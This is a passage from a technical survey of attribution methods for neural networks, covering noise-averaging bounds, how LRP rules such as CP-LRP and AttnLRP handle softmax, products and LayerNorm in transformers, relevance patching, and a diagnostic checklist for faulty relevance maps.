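For β = 1 and only five layers, the range is $16 \times 3 \times 16 = 768$. The required number of copies grows with the square of the range, so it increases by a factor of almost 590,000, to about 109 million. A tighter argument uses the fact that with β = 1 the total absolute relevance can at most triple at each layer. This limits the range to $3^5 = 243$, but still requires about 11 million copies. At 50 layers the original formula gives a range of roughly $10^{30}$. The bound for β = 1 is correct and does not depend on weight norms, but it is too large to be useful in practice.

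Even the 185 copies for β = 0 achieve less than they seem to. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so if they share a total relevance of 1, the average score is 0.00002. An error of 0.1 is 5,000 times as large. At most ten pixels can have an expected score of 0.1 or more, so a blank map would also be within 0.1 of the expected score at almost every pixel. For an error of 0.00001, half the average score, the formula gives 18 billion copies.

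Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, but real scores usually vary much less than their theoretical range. If the standard deviation of a pixel's score equals its mean, averaging over 50 perturbed copies reduces the standard error to 14% of the mean. The experiments are therefore a better guide than the bounds to how many copies a user needs.

### Raw and normalised deviations

Binder and colleagues measured convergence on 1,000 ImageNet images with the two-set stability test from their comparison of LRP-γ and lifted-γ. They tested both the raw averages and averages rescaled to length 1. The table shows how many times larger the median distance was for the gradient methods than for LRP-β, with ResNet-50, Gaussian noise and 25 copies per set.

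| Comparison | Raw maps | Normalised maps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and LRP-β, β = 0 | 447 | 2.2 |
| Gradient and LRP-β, β = 1 | 69 | 1.0 |
| Gradient × input and LRP-β, β = 0 | 337 | 5.4 |
| Gradient × input and LRP-β, β = 1 | 52 | 2.4 |

The raw distances mainly reflect the scale of the values being averaged. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every gradient, and so doubles the distance between two averages, but it doesn't change a relevance map propagated from a starting value of 1. Neither map's pattern becomes noisier. In this comparison, "gradient" also means the squared gradient, which would quadruple.

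Normalising removes this effect. For β = 0, a ratio of 447 falls to 2.2, so differences in scale account for a factor of roughly 200. For β = 1, the advantage disappears. Faster convergence on raw maps is therefore no reason to expect a visibly cleaner heatmap, since heatmap software usually rescales the scores.

Gradient × input is the fairer comparison for LRP, and LRP keeps part of its advantage over it. The normalised ratio for β = 0 rises from 5.4 with 25 copies to 8.0 with 100, while the raw ratio stays at about 337. The normalised ratio probably rises because gradient × input averages over 25 copies are still mostly noise. Two unrelated maps scaled to length 1 are about 1.4 apart, however small the noise was before scaling, so the distance between the averages starts to fall only when their common signal becomes visible above the noise.

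LRP-β with β = 0 converges fastest, but averaging cannot restore the differences between classes that this rule loses.

### Cost and cheaper alternatives

Averaging over fifty perturbed copies of an input takes fifty forward and fifty backward passes. This is practical for a mid-sized image classifier, but Binder and colleagues consider several hundred copies impractical. NoiseGrad takes more computation than SmoothGrad because a network usually has many more weights to perturb than input values. FusionGrad with ten noisy inputs for each of ten noisy networks requires 100 maps.

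Some methods achieve a similar effect in a single pass. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* proposes replacing every ReLU with softplus when computing the map. For a single layer, this is equivalent to averaging over a suitable kind of noise. The threshold detector's slope, for instance, would rise gradually from 0 to 1, much as it does under SmoothGrad. The equivalence does not hold for a deep network, and strictly speaking the map explains a slightly different network. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also softens the on-off decisions with a formula instead of repeated sampling, and reports that users can combine this with averaging.

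Simply blurring the relevance map takes even less computation. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compared blurring with SmoothGrad in a test that arranges several images in a grid and checks whether the relevance falls in the right cell. Blurred maps did significantly better in most cases, for both Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, except that blurring did not help gradient × input on ResNet18. Blurring also let relevance leak into neighbouring cells, and finding the right cell requires much less precision than scoring individual pixels.

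### Why averaging may fail on large transformers

The obvious obstacle is the amount of computation. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token can have its own relevance map. Explaining a 200-token answer with 50 perturbed copies per token takes 10,000 backward passes through a model with billions of weights.

It is also unclear what would count as a small perturbation of a text. Words are discrete, so the noise has to be added to the embeddings, and a noisy embedding generally corresponds to no word. Many transformers then rescale each token's vector in their first layers, so if the noise is as large as the embedding, about half of the rescaled vector is noise. The recommendation of 10% to 20% noise comes from photographs, and there is little reason to expect it to carry over to text. Bykov and colleagues left language tasks to future work.

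A more basic problem is that the expected score may not exist, because some propagation rules divide by a number that can pass through zero when the input changes. In the earlier neuron with contributions of 1 and −10.9, LRP-γ with γ = 10 has a denominator of 0.1 and gives the first input a score of 110. If noise lowers that input's contribution to 0.98, the denominator becomes −0.12 and the score becomes −90. A copy with a denominator of 0.001 would have a score of about 10,900, which alone would shift an average over 50 copies by 218. When the noise can bring the denominator arbitrarily close to zero on either side, the expected score does not exist, and the average does not converge, however many copies are added.

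The instability of LRP-γ on SwinV2-Tiny, the only transformer Binder and colleagues tested, fits this. LRP-γ compared worse with gradient methods when more copies were used. For γ = 1000 and Gaussian noise, the normalised ratio to gradient × input fell from 0.8 with 25 copies to 0.6 with 100. They also found signs that a few images with very large deviations slowed convergence at γ = 100. LRP-β, whose denominators cannot cancel, converged faster than the gradient on the same network.

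SmoothGrad's worse-than-random masking score on LLaMA 2 with Wikipedia text suggests another limit of averaging. Averaging removes errors that vary between perturbed copies of the input, but an error that recurs in every copy, because a rule mishandles the softmax or the noise disrupts the model, remains however many copies are averaged.

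## Telling gradient noise from faulty rules in transformers

A transformer's relevance map can look noisy even when the gradient is steady. Attention layers contain products and a softmax, and normalisation layers contain a division. A propagation rule that mishandles one of these operations can cause huge scores or flipped signs. Raising γ or averaging will not correct such a rule, so the right fix depends on whether the noise comes from the gradient or the rule.

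### The operations involved

A transformer represents each token as a vector, and its attention layers update these vectors by mixing in information from other tokens. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It multiplies the query of token $j$ by the key of token $i$ and rescales the result to get a matching score $Z_{ji}$. A softmax converts the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1, and the layer uses them to average the values:

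$$A_{ji} = \frac{e^{Z_{ji}}}{\sum_{i'} e^{Z_{ji'}}}, \qquad O_j = \sum_i A_{ji} V_i.$$

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean from a vector and divides the result by its standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a similar range from layer to layer.

### Relevance on a zero activation

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 can safely divide by a small activation because the neuron's relevance shrinks at the same rate. This works only if a neuron with zero activation also has zero relevance. The softmax can violate this condition because it turns a matching score of 0 into a positive attention weight.

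Suppose two matching scores are 0 and 1.1, so the attention weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and the weights have relevances of 1 and 2. Some early versions of LRP for transformers used the identity rule here, which passes each weight's relevance unchanged to its matching score, so the score of 0 gets a relevance of 1. If that score is the sum of two contributions, LRP-ε with ε = 0.000001 divides the relevance between them as follows. The second and third rows show the effect of a small change in one contribution.

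| Contributions | Matching score | LRP-ε scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | 0 | 3,000,000 and −3,000,000 |
| 3 and −2.99 | 0.01 | 300 and −299 |
| 3 and −3.01 | −0.01 | −300 and 301 |

Both scores change sign between the last two rows, although the attention weights barely change. This happens because the identity rule gave relevance to a number that was zero. The resulting map looks like an extreme case of gradient noise, even though the gradient has hardly changed. The mistake is hard to trace because the scores explode only at the next step of the backward pass.

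Another early approach approximates the softmax by a linear function plus a constant, and divides the constant's relevance equally among the matching scores. This approach has the same flaw. Achtibat and colleagues tried both approaches on LLaMA 2 with a question about a Wikipedia article on Mount Everest. The relevance scores reached about $\pm 10^{15}$, and the maps resembled random noise. On the same text, the scores from CP-LRP and AttnLRP stayed between −4 and 4.

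### Relevance counted twice

Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and the product has a relevance of 2. LRP-ε is a rule for linear layers, so applying it here requires treating one factor as a constant. The other factor then receives the full relevance of 2. Applying the rule twice, once with each factor held constant, gives a total relevance of 4 instead of 2. Achtibat and colleagues prove that the same doubling happens for a whole matrix product.

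Double counting can change the ranking of tokens because it doubles the relevance that passes through the attention layer but not the relevance that bypasses it through a skip connection. If one token should get 6 through the skip connection and another should get 4 through attention, double counting gives them 6 and 8. The error also compounds for relevance that passes through several products.

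Gradient × input has a similar problem. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived what it does to the total relevance in an attention layer. Let $x_i$ be the tokens that supply the keys and values, $x'_j$ the tokens that supply the queries, $y_j$ the outputs, and $q_{ij}$ the matching scores. If the tokens and matching scores both average zero under the attention weights, then

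$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

The covariance measures how strongly the matching scores vary with the token vectors, and it is unlikely to be zero because the scores depend on those vectors. The factor of 2 comes from counting the matching score once for the key and again for the query. As a result, some attention layers may have too much influence on the map and others too little.

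LayerNorm causes the opposite problem. Doubling its input vector doubles the standard deviation too, so the output stays almost the same. The gradient is therefore close to zero in the direction of the input vector, and gradient × input loses nearly all the relevance:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]} \sum_i R(y_i).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant inside LayerNorm, unrelated to LRP-ε. With the common value of $10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, only a millionth of the total remains. The individual scores can still be large, but they almost cancel.

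### How CP-LRP and AttnLRP handle the softmax

CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues introduced, treats the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants. Attention then becomes a linear layer with the attention weights as its weights, so LRP-0 applies directly. To implement CP-LRP, the user stops the gradient at these two places and then runs gradient × input. This takes no more computation than the ordinary gradient.

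All the relevance in an attention layer therefore flows through the values, not the queries or keys. The map can show which token's information the layer used, but not which words caused the layer to attend to that token. CP-LRP is still gradient × input on a simplified network, so it removes the faults in attention and LayerNorm but not the gradient noise from the linear layers. This explains why CP-LRP improved so much on a vision transformer when Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and their co-workers switched to the γ-rule.

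AttnLRP also treats LayerNorm's divisor as a constant, but it splits the relevance of a product equally between the two factors. In the example above, the attention weight and the value would each get 1. For the softmax, it uses a linear approximation at the current matching scores:

$$R(Z_{ji}) = Z_{ji}\Big(R(A_{ji}) - A_{ji}\sum_{i'} R(A_{ji'})\Big).$$

For matching scores of 0 and 1.1, this gives 0 × (1 − 0.25 × 3) = 0 and 1.1 × (2 − 0.75 × 3) = −0.275. A matching score of zero gets no relevance, so the relevance doesn't explode. In the last two rows of the table, the contributions now get roughly 0.75 and −0.75, whether the matching score is positive or negative.

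The two attention weights have a total relevance of 3, but the matching scores receive only −0.275. The constant in the linear approximation absorbs the rest. Achtibat and colleagues consider this appropriate because a softmax over $N$ zeros still outputs $1/N$ for each, so part of its output does not come from the input.

At the softmax step, AttnLRP's rule gives the same result as gradient × input. It prevents the explosion but can't smooth an erratic softmax gradient. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that skipping the softmax, as CP-LRP does, reduces gradient shattering from this layer, and they recommend this approach for vision transformers when efficiency matters.

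The linear approximation can also be poor. Suppose two matching scores are both 10, so each attention weight is 0.5. The slope predicts that lowering the first score to zero would reduce its weight by 2.5, but the weight can only fall by 0.5. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies large, similar matching scores as a likely source of errors. It also suggests that LRP may spread relevance evenly when the matching scores are all close to zero. The second problem seems less serious for AttnLRP's softmax rule, which multiplies by the matching score and so gives almost no relevance to scores near zero.

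### Finding answers in a text

Achtibat and colleagues compared the two methods on SQuAD v2, a dataset of questions about short texts in which the correct answer is marked. They used only questions the model had answered correctly. Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token was part of the marked answer. Overlap measures how closely the set of all tokens with positive relevance matches the marked answer, and 1 is a perfect match.

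| Method | Mixtral 8x7b: top-1 | Mixtral 8x7b: overlap | Flan-T5-XL: top-1 | Flan-T5-XL: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Gradient × input | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

AttnLRP was far better on Mixtral but only slightly better on Flan-T5. On Mixtral, CP-LRP had lower top-1 accuracy than gradient × input, so treating attention weights as constants did not solve the main problem there.

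The researchers attribute the contrast to the architecture. They describe Flan-T5 as a model with standard attention and simple feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Mixtral's feed-forward layers are gated, meaning that they multiply two activations together:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1 x) \odot W_2 x,$$

where SiLU is a smooth activation function and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Mixtral also has several alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses another softmax to decide how much each one contributes.

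The test measures how well a map agrees with the marked answer, not how faithful it is to the model. A model may use words outside the marked answer to locate it, and a faithful map would highlight those words too. The researchers accept this limitation and consider the test good enough to show a trend. A difference of 0.46 is hard to dismiss, but a difference of 0.03 is little evidence of which map is more faithful.

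### The opposite result on BERT

To judge the methods, You et al. removed one feature at a time, measured the change in the logit (the leave-one-out score), and correlated these changes with the relevance scores. Leave-one-out scores depend only on a model's inputs and outputs, so two programs that compute the same function must have identical leave-one-out scores.

AttnLRP does not have this property, as a product of three numbers shows. With inputs of 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24.

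| Calculation | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Both AttnLRP maps satisfy conservation, so checking their totals would not reveal the problem. AttnLRP's rule for a product of $N$ factors gives each factor $1/N$ of the relevance, so treating the calculation as a single product would give 8, 8 and 8. Rewriting the network in a standard form before explaining it, as users already do with batch normalisation, might therefore make the maps depend less on how the calculation is written.

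The researchers also built two small attention networks without a softmax and trained them on handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied the queries, keys and values in a different order. AttnLRP's maps for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, but only 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for both networks, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so a map can be unaffected by the order and still be inaccurate. This particular reordering isn't possible in an ordinary transformer, because the softmax comes between the two multiplications.

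The more practical evidence comes from BERT, a 12-layer language model, on two sets of film reviews: the short SST reviews and the much longer IMDB reviews. The masking score is the difference between LeRF and MoRF.

| Method | SST: correlation | SST: masking | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

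CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on SST, but the two methods barely differed on IMDB. In the masking tests, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST and CP-LRP did slightly better on IMDB.

The last row shows that leave-one-out is an imperfect standard. On IMDB, ranking the words by their leave-one-out scores gave less than half the masking score of either LRP method. A likely reason is that long reviews are repetitive. If a review contains both "brilliant" and "superb", removing either word may change the prediction little because the other remains. Leave-one-out would then give both words low scores, even though removing both may change the prediction.

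You and colleagues also replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in selected layers. Agreement with leave-one-out improved most in the middle and later layers, with single-layer peaks around layers 6 and 10 on SST. They conclude that passing relevance through the softmax is a major source of error. But the switch also changes how the method divides relevance between the attention weights and the values, so the experiment does not show that the softmax accounts for the whole improvement.

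### What would settle the disagreement

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the models and tests differed. On IMDB reviews, AttnLRP had a better masking score than CP-LRP with LLaMA 2 but a slightly worse one with BERT. Since the dataset was the same, the difference probably comes from the model or the experimental set-up. LLaMA 2, like Mixtral, has gated feed-forward layers, which BERT lacks.

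This suggests that much of AttnLRP's advantage may come from the gates and Mixtral's expert selection rather than from ordinary attention. The 2022 version of CP-LRP has special rules only for attention and LayerNorm and uses gradient × input elsewhere, which would count relevance twice at every gate. So CP-LRP could still be better inside attention layers, as the BERT results suggest.

Researchers could combine CP-LRP's treatment of attention with AttnLRP's equal split at the gates, and compare the hybrid with both methods on BERT, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. They would need to remove tokens the same way throughout, because Achtibat and colleagues set a token's embedding to zero, while You and colleagues blocked attention to the token. Removing pairs or larger groups of tokens as well as single ones would show how much redundancy affects the result. If the hybrid matched AttnLRP on Mixtral, the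 gates rather than the attention softmax would explain most of the gap between the two original methods.

Such a comparison must also specify what "CP-LRP" means. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and used no special rule for the activation functions in the feed-forward layers. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, in these layers. At an input of −0.75, GELU's slope is almost zero, but its output is 0.23 times its input. Gradient × input would therefore remove almost all the relevance at this point, while the identity rule passes it through unchanged. The identity rule is safe for GELU because GELU outputs zero for an input of zero.

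### Relevance patching for internal components

LRP can also assign scores to components inside a model, such as the output of one attention layer. Activation patching is the standard way to measure a component's effect. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies the component's activation from the second run into the first, and records how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient.

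Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient with the corresponding factor from LRP:

$$c = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{original}})^\top \rho, \qquad R_i = a_i \rho_i.$$

Like attribution patching, relevance patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The researchers tested it on 100 pairs of prompts in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The model has to complete the sentence with the recipient's name, and the second prompt in each pair swaps the two people. The table shows each method's correlation with activation patching for the residual stream (the token vectors that skip connections carry from layer to layer), the attention outputs and the feed-forward outputs. Each cell lists attribution patching first and relevance patching second.

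| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

Across the eight models in the study, relevance patching was better in 23 of 24 comparisons, the exception being the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. Relevance patching's correlations were lowest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so it may be less reliable on the much larger models now in use. All the prompts also follow a few fixed templates.

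Rezaei Jafari and colleagues present their method as a remedy for noisy gradients, but their choice of rules suggests a more specific explanation for the improvement. They treated LayerNorm's divisor as a constant, used the identity rule for activation functions, and split relevance equally at the gates in Qwen2 and Gemma2. The linear layers used LRP-0, which does not limit cancellation, and attention had no special rule, so the improvement must come from these changes. GPT-2 has no gates, so LayerNorm and the activation functions account for its whole gain. The identity rule replaces slopes with average slopes, which may well smooth the gradient, but the study does not separate this effect from that of correcting LayerNorm.

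In a second experiment, on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, relevance patching found sets of internal features about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps along its path.

Other recent work tries to make such methods easier to apply. DynamicLRP, the method in *Always Keep Your Promises*, passes relevance back through an operation only after that operation has received relevance from everything it feeds. When it cannot yet calculate a share, it records the operation's forward calculation and propagation rule, and completes the step later. This helps with unfamiliar architectures, but the user still needs a suitable rule for each operation. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) also aims to score internal components efficiently, and cites both AttnLRP and relevance patching.

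### A diagnostic procedure

These checks can help find the cause of a suspicious map. They work best in this order because the early ones need only one or two backward passes.

1. **Check conservation at every operation.** Add up the relevance before and after each step, including any share that a bias absorbs. A total that doubles at a product indicates double counting, and one that nearly disappears at LayerNorm suggests that the gradient is passing through the divisor. Some loss at the softmax is normal with AttnLRP. Gradient noise alone does not change the totals under LRP-0, so a failed check points to a faulty rule. A correct total does not clear the rule, as the product of three numbers showed.

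2. **Look for exploding values.** Record the largest absolute score in each layer, together with the activation it belongs to. A sudden jump just below a softmax suggests that a zero activation received relevance. Increasing ε tenfold is a simple test. In the first row of the table of matching scores, it would reduce the scores from 3,000,000 to 300,000, whereas ordinary gradient noise would hardly change while ε remained tiny. Repeating the calculation with more decimal places can rule out rounding error. Achtibat and colleagues used a 16-bit number format to save memory and leave its effect on relevance scores to future work.

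3. **Swap one rule at a time.** Keep the model, input and target fixed, and change only the rule for one type of operation. If LRP-γ in the linear layers improves the masking score, cancellation there is a likely cause. If the main improvement comes from blocking relevance at the softmax or splitting it equally at the gates, the original rule for that operation is the more likely culprit. Comparing maps for slightly altered inputs also helps, because a faulty rule, unlike gradient noise, may give the same wrong ranking each time.

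4. **Compare the map with leave-one-out on a small sample.** A text of 512 tokens takes 513 runs of the model, so 20 such texts take about 10,000. Remove some groups of related words too, since single removals can miss evidence that the text repeats. If a map disagrees with the single removals but predicts the group removals well, redundancy in the text is a better explanation than either gradient noise or a faulty rule.
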